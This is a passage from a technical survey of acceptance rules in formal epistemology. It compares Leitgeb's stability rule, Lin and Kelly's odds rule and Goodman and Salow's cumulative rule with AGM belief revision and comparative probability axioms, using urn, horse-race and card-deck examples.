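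Goodman and Salow's coin example shows the same problem more clearly. Suppose you believe that heads will come up within seven flips, and the first flip lands tails. You should now believe only that heads will come up by the eighth flip, not by the seventh. This change violates Preservation, but Goodman and Salow think it is exactly right.

The stability test works in the same way here, even though the example has infinitely many worlds. If the chance of heads is h, the first head comes on flip n with probability h(1 − h)ⁿ⁻¹, and later than flip n with probability (1 − h)ⁿ. The ratio between the two is h/(1 − h) whatever n is. If h is above the threshold, "heads within n flips" is therefore stable for every n, and the agent believes that the very first flip will land heads. Otherwise it is stable for no n, and she believes nothing about the number of flips. With a fair coin, for example,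 she does not even believe that heads will come up within a thousand flips. Goodman and Salow credit Kelly and Lin with a result of this kind, and it is hard to see how a defender of the rule could welcome it. Appealing to context would help only if the question changed, say to whether the coin will need more than a thousand flips.

Another well-known counterexample to Rational Monotonicity is weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Non-monotonic Logic* describes someone who believes that Verdi was Italian and that Bizet and Satie were French. She then learns that Verdi and Bizet were compatriots. She no longer knows which country they came from, but she still believes that Satie was French. She also now thinks that Verdi and Satie may have been compatriots. When she learns that they were, it follows that all three came from the same country, and she is supposed to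 suspend judgement about whether Satie was French.

But suppose that she considered only France and Italy, and was 90% confident of each nationality, independently of the others. The first piece of news leaves four possibilities. Either Satie was French and the other two were both Italian (0.45) or both French (0.45), or Satie was Italian and the other two were both Italian (0.05) or both French (0.05). The second leaves only "all French" and "all Italian", with odds of nine to one in favour of "all French", so she has no reason to suspend judgement. At thresholds below about 0.82, the stability rule has her believe that Satie was French after each piece of news. At higher thresholds she does not believe it after the first, so she has no such belief to keep after the second.

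### An urn and the Or rule

The urn from the earlier example holds four red balls, three green and three blue, and the agent has a threshold of one half and distinguishes all three colours from the start.

- **Given that the ball is green**, she believes that it is not blue, simply by logic.
- **Given that the ball is not green**, it is red or blue. Red is more probable, at 0.4 against 0.3, so she believes that it is red, and therefore that it is not blue.
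- **Before she learns anything**, she does not believe that it is not blue, because, as before, only Ω is stable.

So she would believe "not blue" if she learned green, and also if she learned not-green, but she does not believe it given "green or not green", which is no evidence. Mierzewski uses this example to refute the Or rule, and it also refutes the exclusive version, since green and not-green cannot both be true.

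The failure can occur at any threshold t and with any set of at least three worlds. Mierzewski produces it by giving one world a probability that is at most t but more than t/(2 − t), and splitting the rest equally between two others. At a threshold of 0.9, for example, probabilities of 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075 work. The failure can also occur without ties. The agent with the horses would believe that horse 2 lost if she heard that horse 3 had won, and also if she heard that horse 3 had lost, but she does not believe it now. With three worlds and a threshold of one half, the Or rule fails, ties aside, whenever no world has a probability above one half. If we draw a distribution at random, as Douven and Rott did, that happens a quarter of the time.

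The second case in the urn example is also odd because the agent starts to believe "not blue" on evidence that lowers its probability. When she learns that the ball is not green, the probability of "not blue" falls from 0.7 to 4/7, or about 0.57.

Either answer to "Is the ball green?" removes her reason for caution about "not blue". Before she has an answer, learning that the ball is green or blue would lower the probability of "not blue" to one half. Once she knows that the ball is not green, the same news would mean that it is blue. That would refute "not blue", and the definition of stability ignores evidence that refutes the belief. If she knows instead that the ball is green, she would learn nothing from the same news.

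### Accepting now what one will accept anyway

Lin and Kelly argue that if you know you will accept a proposition whatever you learn, you should accept it already. This agent violates that principle. They compare it to the reflection principle, which ties a person's present opinions to the opinions she expects to have later. Mierzewski compares it to the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, that you should choose an action now if you would choose it whether you learned that some event will happen or that it will not.

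The urn example can be made to look worse than it does in Mierzewski's version. Suppose a friend has seen the ball and will answer one question. If the agent asks whether it is green, she will end up believing that it is not blue, whatever the answer. Green and blue are equally common, so if she asks instead whether it is blue, she will end up believing that it is not green, whatever the answer. She can therefore decide in advance which of these beliefs to acquire by choosing the question.

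Mierzewski describes, without endorsing, a reply that separates supposing a proposition from learning it. If "given green" means "on the supposition that the ball is green", the agent is committed to "not blue" both on that supposition and on the supposition that the ball is not green. She knows that one of the two is true, so it looks incongruous for her to refuse to believe "not blue" already. But "given green" may instead describe what she believes after learning that the ball is green. The ball must be green or not green, but she may not have learned which, and until she does she lacks the information that would support the belief.

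This is a fair answer to someone who thinks that the Or rule is just logic. The ball being green is different from the agent learning that it is green, and a rule for belief can treat the two differently. It is a much weaker answer to Lin and Kelly, whose principle is already about learning. Once the friend has promised to say whether the ball is green, the agent knows that she will learn either that it is or that it isn't, and she knows what she will believe afterwards.

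Savage's principle is also less of a threat than it first appears. People who maximise expected utility obey it because an action's expected utility is an average of its expected utilities in the two cases. Probabilities average in the same way, which is why 0.7 lies between 1 and 4/7. Stability is not an average, so this reasoning does not apply to it. But an agent who bets according to her probabilities will still obey Savage's principle in everything she does, however strange her beliefs are.

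A problem with that defence is that if probabilities guide all her choices, it is unclear what her outright beliefs are for. Lin and Kelly think that much of the appeal of outright belief is that it lets us reason with propositions without consulting the probabilities behind them. Someone who cannot argue by cases could not, for instance, justify a policy by arguing that it achieves its aim either way. The failure of the Or rule is therefore serious for anyone who wants to reason with beliefs in this way, though it matters less to someone who sees beliefs as a summary of the probabilities.

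The failure goes in only one direction. Goodman and Salow discuss the companion principle that you should not believe a proposition now if you are sure you won't believe it after your next discovery, whatever that turns out to be. The stability rule obeys this principle. Whatever question the agent is about to have answered, at least one possible answer is compatible with her strongest belief, and by Rational Monotonicity she would keep all her beliefs on learning it. So she never holds a belief that she would lose after every possible answer, though she sometimes lacks a belief that she would have after any of them. The stability rule also satisfies a restricted form of the Or rule.

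### Compared with a plain probability threshold

The plain threshold relation, "B has probability at least t given A", obeys different rules. The following comparison is for thresholds strictly between one half and 1.

| Rule | Plausibility ranking | Stability rule | Plain threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| And | Yes | Yes | No |
| Very Cautious Monotonicity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cautious Monotonicity | Yes | Yes | No |
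| Rational Monotonicity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cut | Yes | No | No |
| Or | Yes | No | No |
| Exclusive Or | Yes | No | Yes |

Mierzewski notes that the stability rule satisfies every rule of System O except weak Or. This makes it hard to place among the known systems, because most of them include Cut, and those that include Rational Monotonicity usually include Or too.

The urn shows how the two probabilistic rules differ. With the threshold at 0.55, the stability rule gives the same verdicts as before, but an agent who uses the plain threshold believes "not blue" at the outset (0.7), given green (1) and given not-green (0.57). Her beliefs fit together across these cases, as the exclusive Or rule requires. But if she learns that the ball is green or blue, the probability of "not blue" drops to one half and she gives it up. She had not ruled that news out, and even expected it, because "green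 or blue" has probability 0.6. An agent who follows the stability rule avoids having to give up "not blue" only because she did not believe it to begin with.

Under a plain threshold rule, learning something she already believed can make an agent reverse another belief, which is worse than giving it up. Suppose three horses have chances of 0.38, 0.22 and 0.40, and the threshold is 0.6. The agent believes that horse 3 will lose (0.60) and that horse 1 will lose (0.62). Then she learns that horse 3 did lose. Horse 1's chance rises to 0.38/0.60, or about 0.63, so she now believes that horse 1 won.

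Goodman and Salow report that such reversals are impossible at thresholds above (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62. Suppose that, with a threshold of t, she believes p and q, learns p, and then believes not-q. Before she learned p, its probability was at least t, and the probability of not-q given p was also at least t, so the probability of "p and not-q" was at least t². But she believed q, so that probability was at most 1 − t. Both bounds can hold only if t² ≤ 1 − t, which is false when t is above about 0.62. Under the stability rule, no threshold allows such a reversal, because Rational Monotonicity guarantees that she keeps her belief in q.

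An agent can therefore reason by cases, at least when the cases exclude each other, or keep her beliefs whenever she learns something they did not rule out, but not both. Lin and Kelly's impossibility theorem suggests that the choice also arises for rules other than these two. As Mierzewski reads its proof, no acceptance rule that meets some plausible conditions can satisfy both Or and Rational Monotonicity.

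## Other threshold rules and the conflict with standard belief revision

An agent with both probabilities and outright beliefs can respond to evidence E in two ways. She can condition her probabilities on E and then apply her acceptance rule to the result. Or she can apply the rule first and then revise her beliefs by a method that does not consult the probabilities. Lin and Kelly require both routes to lead to the same beliefs, and they call this requirement tracking. Let σ_P(E) be the strongest belief she plans to have after learning E when her probabilities are P, and let P′ be the result of conditioning P on E. Tracking then says that, for every E of positive probability,

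σ_P(E) = σ_P′(Ω).

The stability rule's selection functions satisfy this equation because they are defined by conditioning first. But an agent who uses them has to go back to her probabilities whenever she learns something. It is harder to find a method that uses only her beliefs, or a ranking of worlds, and still matches conditioning, and AGM revision is the obvious candidate.

### When the two routes disagree

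Lin and Kelly give a simple case in which no reasonable method of revising beliefs could match the results of a threshold rule. Suppose someone believes whatever follows from the propositions with a probability of at least 3/4. Three lottery tickets have chances of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 of winning. "Ticket 2 loses" and "ticket 3 loses" both just reach the threshold, so she believes that ticket 1 will win. Then she learns that the organisers have withdrawn ticket 3. Ticket 1's chance of winning rises to 2/3, but the probability that ticket 2 loses falls to 2/3, below the threshold, so she no longer believes that ticket 1 will win. Learning that ticket 3 will lose has made her give up a belief that entails it, even though that belief has become more probable. Someone who worked from her beliefs alone would have no reason to do this.

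The stability rule disagrees less sharply with AGM revision when the stable propositions serve as spheres. Mierzewski describes an urn whose balls are either 30% or 70% black, each with probability one half. The agent draws ten balls, replacing each one, and her threshold is one half. If four of the ten are black, the probability that the urn is the 30% one rises to about 0.845, so if she conditions first and then applies the stability rule, she believes that it is the 30% urn. But before the draw, her smallest stable proposition was compatible with drawing four black balls from either urn, so if she revises by AGM, she has no opinion about which urn it is.

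### Why AGM revision cannot track conditioning

Lin and Kelly proved that, with at least three worlds, no "sensible" acceptance rule lets AGM revision track conditioning. A sensible rule meets four conditions:

1. It never produces contradictory beliefs.
2. For each world, there is a whole region of probability measures, not just a line or some scattered points, where the agent believes that this world is the actual one.
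3. There is also a region where her strongest belief leaves more than one world open.
4. If she believes that ω is the actual world, she goes on believing it as her probabilities move in a straight line towards certainty in ω.

These demands are weak, and none requires her beliefs to be probable. The only AGM postulates the theorem uses are Inclusion (she adds nothing beyond what her old beliefs and the news together entail) and Preservation (she gives nothing up if the news is compatible with her old beliefs).

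To see how the proof works, suppose an agent tracks conditioning and obeys both postulates. In a race between two horses, she believes that one will win only if it is more than three times as likely to win as the other. Now suppose three horses race, with chances of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15.

1. If she learned that horse 2 had lost, the chances of horses 1 and 3 would be in the ratio 0.50 to 0.15, which is more than three to one, so she would believe that horse 1 had won. By Inclusion, her present beliefs and the news must already entail this, so she must already believe that horse 3 will lose.
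2. If she learned that horse 1 had lost, the ratio of horse 2 to horse 3 would be 0.35 to 0.15, which is less than three to one, so she would be undecided. But suppose she now leaves horse 2 open. Then the news would be compatible with her beliefs, and by Preservation she would still believe that horse 3 had lost and conclude that horse 2 had won. So she cannot leave horse 2 open.
3. She must therefore believe now that horse 1 will win. By Preservation, she would still believe it on learning that horse 3 had lost. But the ratio of horse 1 to horse 2 is only 0.50 to 0.35, so she should be undecided.

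Changing the three-to-one standard does not help. Suppose she picks horse 1 over horse 3 when horse 1 is more than α times as probable, and horse 2 over horse 3 when horse 2 is more than β times as probable. If horse 1 is more than α/β times as probable as horse 2, we can give horse 3 a probability low enough for her to pick horse 1 over it but too high for her to pick horse 2 over it. The same steps then show that she must pick horse 1 over horse 2. If horse 1 is less than α/β times as probable as horse 2, she must pick horse 2 by the same reasoning. She can therefore be undecided between the two only when horse 1 is exactly α/β times as probable as horse 2.

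But condition 3 requires a region of measures where she leaves at least two worlds open. The ratio between the probabilities of those two worlds takes many different values within the region. If she learned that the actual world was one of the two, Inclusion and Preservation together would leave her undecided at each of these ratios, which is impossible.

So an agent who tracks conditioning with a sensible rule has to give up Inclusion or Preservation. The stability rule violates Inclusion. At a threshold of 0.75, it at first leaves open which of the three horses won. When the agent learns that horse 2 lost, she comes to believe that horse 1 won. Lin and Kelly prefer to give up Preservation.

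### The odds rule

Lin and Kelly compare worlds in pairs. The agent chooses a number q greater than 1 and leaves a world open exactly when it is at least 1/q as probable as the likeliest world compatible with her evidence:

σ(E) = {ω ∈ E : P(ω) ≥ P(v)/q for every v ∈ E}.

One world beats another when it is more than q times as probable, and σ(E) contains the unbeaten worlds in E. If u beats v and v beats w, then u beats w, so the relation is a strict partial order. It need not be a ranking, because some worlds may be too close in probability for either to beat the other. For example, let q = 3, and let horses 1, 2 and 3 have chances of winning of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15. The world where horse 1 wins beats the world where horse 3 wins, but the world where horse 2 wins neither beats nor is beaten by either of the others. The agent therefore believes that horse 3 will lose. If she learns that horse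 1 has lost, she leaves open whether horse 2 or horse 3 wins and gives up that belief, which violates Preservation.

The rule tracks conditioning because conditioning preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two remaining worlds, and so never changes which worlds beat which. Once the agent has the order, she no longer needs the probabilities to update her beliefs. With three worlds, only 19 orders are possible. Lin and Kelly also prove a converse. If a rule tracks conditioning, meets condition 4 and always selects the unbeaten worlds in some such order, then the order must depend on the odds between pairs of worlds. This is because whether ω beats v determines what the agent believes when she learns that one of the two is actual, and her probabilities then depend only on the ratio between the probabilities of ω and v.

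The required odds can differ from one pair of hypotheses to another. Lin and Kelly suggest giving more weight to informative hypotheses, so that a physicist would reject quantum mechanics less readily than the vague alternative "anything else". They trace the method of revision to Yoav Shoham and the acceptance rule to Isaac Levi. Levi mentioned the rule in 1996 but rejected it because it lacked a justification from decision theory.

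Selections from a strict partial order obey all of System P, including Cut and the Or rule. Lin and Kelly (2012) show in *A geo-logical solution to the lottery paradox, with applications to conditional logic* that their rules validate exactly Ernest Adams's conditional logic, which has the same rules as System P.

Not every selection function that obeys System P comes from the odds rule. Suppose there are four horses, where horse 1 beats horse 2, horse 3 beats horse 4, and no other pair is comparable. The function that selects the unbeaten worlds in this order obeys System P, but no measure produces the order with a single q. If horse 1 is at least as probable as horse 3, then horse 1 must also beat horse 4. If horse 1 is less probable than horse 3, then horse 3 must also beat horse 2.

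### Believing what is probably false

The odds rule can make an agent believe something improbable. In the urn with four red balls, three green and three blue, red is 4/3 times as probable as either of the other colours. If q = 1.2, this ratio exceeds q, so the agent believes that the ball is red, even though "red" has probability 0.4 and "not red" has probability 0.6.

A higher q avoids this case but not others. With n worlds, the most likely one can be more than q times as likely as each of the others while having a probability only slightly above q/(q + n − 1), which approaches zero as n grows. Goodman and Salow use a deck of cards that is ordinary with probability 0.9 and otherwise a trick deck of 52 aces of spades. Suppose you ask which kind of deck it is and which card you will draw. Each card from the ordinary deck has a probability of about 0.017, while the trick deck has a probability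 of 0.1, almost six times as much, so at q = 5 you believe that you are holding the trick deck.

Lin and Kelly defend the odds rule on the grounds that it lets a person reason from her beliefs alone and still reach the beliefs that conditioning would have given her. They also prove a converse, that any rule that does this through an order on worlds must use odds. They treat acceptance as relative to a question, whose possible answers are the worlds. Accepting "red" then means giving the best-supported answer to "Which colour is the ball?", even though red may not be more likely than not.

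Someone who finds the result unacceptable can ask a coarser question. The odds are nine to one that the deck is ordinary, and if you ask only whether it is, then at q = 5 you believe so. Goodman and Salow grant that asking a coarser question prevents the most extreme cases, though it does not guarantee that beliefs are probable.

If the agent in the urn example asks only the coarser question of whether the ball is red, "not red" is 1.5 times as probable as "red". At q = 1.2 she therefore believes that the ball is not red, even though she believes that it is red when she also distinguishes green from blue. An agent who follows the stability rule can lose a belief when she draws finer distinctions, but she can never reverse one, because her strongest belief always has a probability above one half, and any two propositions that probable must share a world.

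Goodman and Salow also discuss an example from Ian Hacking's 1967 review of a book by Levi. An ordinary deck has probability 1/5, and 52 trick decks, each containing 52 copies of a different card, share the remaining 4/5 equally. You ask which deck you are holding. The ordinary deck is 13 times as probable as each trick deck, so at any q below 4, you believe that the deck is ordinary. Then you draw a card. Only one trick deck contains that card, and that deck is now four times as probable as the ordinary one. You now believe that you are holding that trick deck, and you knew beforehand that any card would reverse your belief. Goodman and Salow grant that a person's best guess can behave like this, which suggests that the odds rule describes guesses better than beliefs.

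### Adding up the likelier worlds

A rule that guarantees probable beliefs has to look at sets of worlds as well as pairs. Goodman and Salow (2021), in *Knowledge from Probability*, proposed such a rule, the one behind the example of the repeatedly flipped coin. At threshold t, this cumulative rule selects

σ(E) = {ω ∈ E : the worlds in E more probable than ω have total probability below t, given E}.

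The strongest belief then has a probability of at least t, and if it includes a world, it includes every other world that is equally probable. Statisticians do something similar when they report the smallest range of values that contains, say, 95% of the probability.

Goodman and Salow derive the rule from a theory of knowledge. On their view, a person may disregard possibilities that are sufficiently less normal than others compatible with her evidence, and they measure normality by probability. If the actual world is among the most probable, she knows everything she believes under the rule.

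Goodman and Salow themselves point out a strange consequence of the cumulative rule. Suppose Alice holds 999 tickets in a lottery, and each of a million other people holds 1,000. At a threshold of 0.99, you believe that Alice will lose, because the worlds likelier than her winning have almost all the probability. But you do not believe this of anyone else, though each of the others is only slightly more likely to win. To avoid this, Goodman and Salow suggest adding an odds test, so that you drop a world only if it is also much less probable than the likeliest one. At this threshold, that means at most a hundredth as probable. They find the combined rule more attractive but use the simpler one in their main discussion.

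When the evidence only rules out whole worlds, the cumulative rule keeps these principles of belief revision:

- **Cautious Monotonicity.** If the agent learns something she already believed, she gives up no beliefs.
- **No reversals.** If she learns something she had left open, she may give up a belief, but she never switches to believing its negation.
- **No doomed beliefs.** She never holds a belief that she would give up whatever the answer to her next question turned out to be.

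To see why she never reverses a belief, let ω be the likeliest world that she had left open and that fits the news. The rule never drops a world while keeping a less probable one, so she had also left open every world likelier than ω. None of those worlds fits the news, since otherwise ω would not be the likeliest open world that does. So ω is the likeliest world once she has learned the news, and the rule always keeps the likeliest world. Her old and new beliefs are all true at ω, so they cannot contradict each other. The same argument works for the odds rule.

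The cumulative rule violates Preservation, as Goodman and Salow's example of the repeatedly flipped coin showed. It also violates Cut in that example, so it must violate Or too, because any selection function that satisfies Or also satisfies Cut. Or fails in the urn at a threshold of 0.55, for instance, because the agent would believe "not blue" whether she learned that the ball is green or that it is not green, but she does not believe it now. The cumulative rule therefore violates both of the postulates that Lin and Kelly's theorem shows to be in conflict, although a sensible rule needs to violate only one.

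### Evidence that cuts across the question

In the first deck example, suppose you ask only whether the deck is ordinary, and your threshold is 0.85. At first you believe that it is. Drawing the ace of spades raises the probability that you have the trick deck to just over 0.85, so you reverse your belief, even though you had left open that you might draw this ace from an ordinary deck. The principle of no reversals does not apply, because the news changes the ratio of the two worlds' probabilities rather than simply ruling one world out.

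You could avoid this by distinguishing enough worlds to express everything you might learn, but then you may have almost no beliefs. Goodman and Salow imagine someone who will watch 100 flips of a fair coin. She should be able to believe that there will not be more than 90 heads, and she can if her worlds are the possible numbers of heads. But each flip she sees changes the ratios between these worlds. To express all her evidence, she needs a world for every sequence of 100 flips. These sequences are all equally probable, so the cumulative rule, the odds rule and the stability rule all leave every one open.

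In *Belief revision normalized*, Goodman and Salow give a case against Preservation that does not depend on the cumulative rule. A bag contains either five red balls and five black, or six red and four black. You draw balls one at a time and put each one back. If the bag has more red balls, you will probably at some point have enough evidence to believe so, and the draw that gives you enough must be red. Suppose the next ball is black. You had left this open, since even the biased bag yields a black ball 40% of the time. A red ball multiplies the odds of bias by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and a black ball by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The two draws multiply the odds by 0.96, so you now have slightly less evidence of bias than before the red ball, when you did not yet believe the bag was biased. You should therefore give up that belief.

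A defender of the stability rule can reply that the rule guarantees Preservation only for evidence the agent can express in terms of her worlds. If her only worlds are "biased" and "unbiased", she too may give up the belief after seeing a black ball. But then her beliefs are stable only if the model leaves out the evidence she expects to see.

Goodman and Salow also describe cases where even Cautious Monotonicity seems to fail. Their most general models guarantee only that a person will not reverse a belief when she learns something she already believed. They recommend looking for useful idealisations that hold in a limited range of cases, rather than exceptionless laws of belief revision.

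### Three rules for the same race

The table compares the rules on the horses with chances of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. It uses a threshold of one half for stability, q = 1.5 for the odds rule and t = 0.7 for the cumulative rule.

| What she learns | Stability | Odds | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | {ω₁, ω₂} | {ω₁, ω₂} | {ω₁, ω₂} |
| Horse 3 loses | {ω₁} | {ω₁, ω₂} | {ω₁, ω₂} |
| Horse 2 loses | {ω₁} | {ω₁} | {ω₁, ω₃} |
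| Horse 1 loses | {ω₂} | {ω₂, ω₃} | {ω₂, ω₃} |

All three rules have the agent believe at first that horse 3 will lose. When she learns that it did, only the stability rule has her conclude that horse 1 won. Under the odds rule, horse 1 is 0.40/0.35, or about 1.14, times as probable as horse 2, which is too small a ratio to rule out horse 2. Under the cumulative rule, horse 1's probability rises to 0.53, still below the threshold of 0.7.

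For the cumulative rule, this result depends on the threshold. At t = 0.5, the cumulative rule also starts with {ω₁, ω₂} and then drops ω₂. The odds rule cannot do this at any q, because a world that no other world beats remains unbeaten when some of the others are ruled out.

The rules differ largely in how they handle more than one rival. If we set q equal to the odds factor t/(1 − t) and use the same t for the other two rules, all three agree whenever there are only two worlds, apart from exact ties. When there are more, each world in a stable proposition must outweigh all the worlds outside it combined. The odds rule compares the likeliest world with each rival separately, so many small rivals count for no more than one. The cumulative rule adds probabilities but stops once the total is high enough, even if the last world it included is barely more probable than the first it left out.

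In *Aggregating Credences into a Belief*, Wang (2022) divides threshold rules that keep beliefs closed and consistent into two types. Local-threshold rules apply a threshold to propositions, as the Lockean thesis does, but let the threshold vary with the probability measure. World-threshold rules apply the threshold to individual worlds.

The odds rule and the cumulative rule apply a threshold to worlds, and no threshold on propositions can reproduce all their results. In the urn, the odds rule accepts "red", which has probability 0.4, but not "not red", which has probability 0.6. In the coin example, the cumulative rule accepts that the first head will come within seven flips but not that it will come on some flip other than the seventh, though the two propositions are equally probable.

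The stability rule fits both of Wang's descriptions. Leitgeb found that an agent who follows it satisfies the Lockean thesis if her threshold is the probability of her strongest belief. That belief also contains exactly the worlds that are at least as probable as its least probable member.

### Two ways to keep AGM revision

Someone who likes both AGM and conditioning can ask for a weaker condition than tracking. When an agent uses the stable propositions as spheres, every belief she gets from AGM revision is one she would also get by conditioning and then applying the stability rule, though AGM revision may give her fewer beliefs.

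Her revised beliefs still satisfy Leitgeb's Humean thesis, but her Lockean threshold may have to move. If the horses' probabilities of winning are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, her threshold must be above 0.65 for {ω₁, ω₂} to be her strongest belief. If she learns that horse 1 has lost and revises by AGM, she comes to believe that horse 2 won. This now has probability 0.58, so her threshold must fall to that level or lower. Mierzewski objects that it is unclear why moving the threshold in this way would be rational, unless one already accepts the AGM postulates.

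It would be simpler to keep the stability rule and raise its single threshold whenever the agent concludes more than AGM allows, but Mierzewski found cases where no threshold works. Raising the threshold works in the three-horse example, where 0.55 is enough to leave horses 1 and 2 both open after the agent learns that horse 3 has lost. But suppose four horses have chances of 0.50, 0.33, 0.12 and 0.05, and the threshold is 0.7. The agent leaves the first three open. When she learns that horse 2 has lost, AGM requires her to leave horses 1 and 3 open, but under the stability rule she believes that horse 1 won. The set {ω₁, ω₃} is stable only up to a threshold of about 0.71, while {ω₁} is stable up to about 0.75, so any threshold high enough to exclude {ω₁} also excludes {ω₁, ω₃}.

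Mierzewski reconciles conditioning under the stability rule with AGM revision by starting from an agent who has only a plausibility ranking of the worlds, either because she has lost her probabilities or because she never had any. Many probability measures would produce this ranking as their system of stable propositions. To add as little as possible to what the ranking contains, she chooses the one with the greatest entropy, −Σ P(ω) log P(ω), which is higher the more evenly a measure spreads its probability. Mierzewski proves that there is always exactly one such measure, and that conditioning it on any evidence and then applying the stability rule gives the same beliefs as AGM revision.

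The measure has a simple form. Suppose the ranks, from most to least plausible, contain r₁, r₂, …, rₙ worlds, and let k be the odds factor. Each world in rank i, other than the last rank, gets probability

k / [(1 + k·r₁)(1 + k·r₂) … (1 + k·rᵢ)],

and the worlds in the last rank share the remainder equally. For this result, Mierzewski uses thresholds above one half and counts a proposition as stable if its probability never falls below t, so that reaching t exactly is enough. If the probability had to stay above t, the agent could always move a little closer to the limit, and no measure would have the greatest entropy.

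The bettor who ranks horses 1 and 2 together at the top and horse 3 below them has a threshold of 0.75, so k is 3. Horses 1 and 2 each get probability 3/7, and horse 3 gets 1/7. If horse 3 loses, horses 1 and 2 are equally probable and the bettor leaves both open, which matches the ranking. If horse 1 loses, horse 2's probability is exactly 0.75, so the bettor believes that horse 2 won, which also matches the ranking.

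The method works because worlds of the same rank have equal probabilities, so no evidence can give the agent a reason to keep one and drop another. Inclusion failed for the horses at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 because horse 1 was slightly more likely to win than horse 2, and the maximum-entropy measure has no such small differences in probability.

Mierzewski's result is compatible with Lin and Kelly's theorem, which concerns agents who keep their full probabilities. Someone who remembers that horse 1 was the favourite would have to ignore that fact to follow AGM, and Mierzewski's result gives her no reason to do so. But it justifies AGM for someone who has only the ranking, provided she accepts the stability rule and has no other information about how probable the worlds are.

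## When a probability exists for threshold one half

At a threshold of one half, the odds factor k is 1. Suppose an agent who follows the stability rule learns that either ω or some world in a set X is actual. She will then believe ω if and only if it is more probable than all the worlds in X together. Her selection function therefore contains many comparisons of probability but no numbers. To find out whether a probability measure lies behind a selection function, we can use an older theory about when comparisons come from probabilities.

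### De Finetti's conditions

Suppose an agent can say, for any two propositions, whether one is at least as likely as the other. In 1931 the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proposed conditions that such an ordering should meet. Van Eijck and Renne list five:

1. The contradiction is not at least as likely as Ω.
2. Every proposition is at least as likely as the contradiction.
3. Of any two propositions, one is at least as likely as the other.
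4. If X is at least as likely as Y, and Y is at least as likely as Z, then X is at least as likely as Z.
5. If Z shares no world with X or Y, then X is at least as likely as Y exactly when "X or Z" is at least as likely as "Y or Z".

Every ordering that comes from a probability measure meets these conditions. The fifth holds because adding Z raises both probabilities by P(Z).

De Finetti wanted to derive numerical probabilities from comparisons alone. Regoli (1998), in *Comparative Probability Orderings*, reports that he managed this with one extra assumption, that for every n the agent can divide the possibilities into n equally likely propositions. An agent meets this assumption if she also has opinions about arbitrarily long series of flips of a coin she thinks fair. She can then measure a horse's chances as precisely as she likes by comparing them with sets of coin sequences. The assumption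 always fails when there are finitely many worlds, but de Finetti conjectured that the five conditions were enough without it.

Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg refuted the conjecture in 1959 with an example of only five worlds. Here the worlds are five horses, a to e, one of which will win.

| Less likely winner | More likely winner |
|---|---|
| c | a or b |
| b or d | a or c |
| a or e | b or c |
| a, b or c | d or e |

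We can show by counting that no measure fits. Horses a, b and c each occur twice in each column, and horses d and e each occur once in each. The columns are therefore balanced lists, so their probabilities have the same total under any measure. But a measure that fits would have to make every entry on the right more probable than the entry beside it on the left, which would make the right-hand total larger.

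An ordering can contain these four comparisons and still meet all of de Finetti's conditions. We can construct one by giving horses a to e the weights 1, 5, 6, 2 and 10 and ranking propositions by total weight. The two sides of each row in the table then tie, at 6, 7, 11 and 12, and no other two mutually exclusive propositions have equal weights. We break each of these ties in favour of the right-hand side, and do the same when both sides gain the same extra horses. The ordering is still transitive, because no more than two propositions share a weight. It also meets the fifth condition, because extra horses never change how we break a tie. The conflict appears only when we add up all four rows.

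Someone with these opinions could be led into a sure loss. She would pay a cent to swap a ticket that pays $1 if c wins for one that pays $1 if a or b wins, and she would make the corresponding swap for every other row. After four swaps she is four cents poorer, and her new tickets together pay exactly what the old ones would have paid, whichever horse wins.

The weights above respect every comparison in the ordering if we let strict comparisons become ties. Regoli notes that the 1959 paper has a second example, with six worlds, for which even this is impossible.

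### Scott's cancellation axiom

Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also found the missing condition, and in 1964 Dana Scott simplified it into the axiom that Wilhelm used for belief sets. If X₁, …, Xₘ and Y₁, …, Yₘ are balanced lists, and each Xᵢ is at least as likely as Yᵢ, the axiom requires each Xᵢ to be exactly as likely as Yᵢ. Konek's *Comparative Probabilities* explains that the two lists contain equally many true propositions whatever happens, so it makes no sense to judge every Xᵢ at least as plausible as Yᵢ and some Xᵢ more plausible than its Yᵢ.

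Scott's theorem shows that the axiom can replace de Finetti's fourth and fifth conditions. Transitivity, for example, follows from the lists X, Y, Z and Y, Z, X, which are balanced whatever the three propositions are. Suppose X is at least as likely as Y, and Y is at least as likely as Z. If Z is also at least as likely as X, the axiom implies that all three pairs are tied, so X is at least as likely as Z. Otherwise, X is at least as likely as Z by the third condition. We can derive the fifth condition in the same way by comparing the list X, "Y or Z" with the list Y, "X or Z".

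*Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) describes this axiom as an infinite list of axioms, one for each length m.

### Comparing one world with a set

A selection function gives fewer comparisons than an ordering of all propositions. A world ω dominates a set X that does not contain it, written ω ≻ X, when σ(X ∪ {ω}) = {ω}. With n worlds, there are n(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) pairs of a world and a non-empty set to check. For five worlds there are 75, whereas a complete ordering compares 496 pairs of propositions.

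A measure must also satisfy two kinds of comparison together: P(ω) > P(X) if ω dominates X, and P(ω) ≤ P(X) if it does not. Unlike in a complete ordering, we cannot define "more likely" here as "at least as likely, but not the other way round". If ω does not dominate {a, b}, then a and b together may be more probable than ω or exactly as probable, and we cannot always tell which from the agent's selections. Only a tie between two single worlds can always be detected, because then neither dominates the other.

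Here is a set of selections that no measure can produce. Suppose x dominates {a, b} and y dominates {c, d}, but x does not dominate {a, c} and y does not dominate {b, d}. Adding up the two dominances gives

P(x) + P(y) > P(a) + P(b) + P(c) + P(d).

Adding up the two failures gives

P(x) + P(y) ≤ P(a) + P(c) + P(b) + P(d).

The right-hand sides are equal, so both cannot be true. In this small case we can also see the problem directly, because the comparisons with x require c to be more probable than b, and those with y require the opposite.

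Mierzewski's representation theorem starts from four basic axioms, S1 to S4, which do not exclude this clash. S1 says that σ(E) is empty only if E is, S2 that σ(E) ⊆ E, and S3 is Rational Monotonicity. S4 says that if σ(A ∪ Xᵢ) = Xᵢ for each of several sets X₁, …, Xₙ, then σ(A ∪ X₁ ∪ … ∪ Xₙ) contains only worlds from those sets. Together they make σ(A) the smallest non-empty set whose members each dominate the rest of A. They put only three restrictions on dominance itself:

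- every world dominates the empty set;
- a world that dominates a set also dominates all its subsets;
- no two worlds dominate each other.

The selections involving x and y can meet all three.

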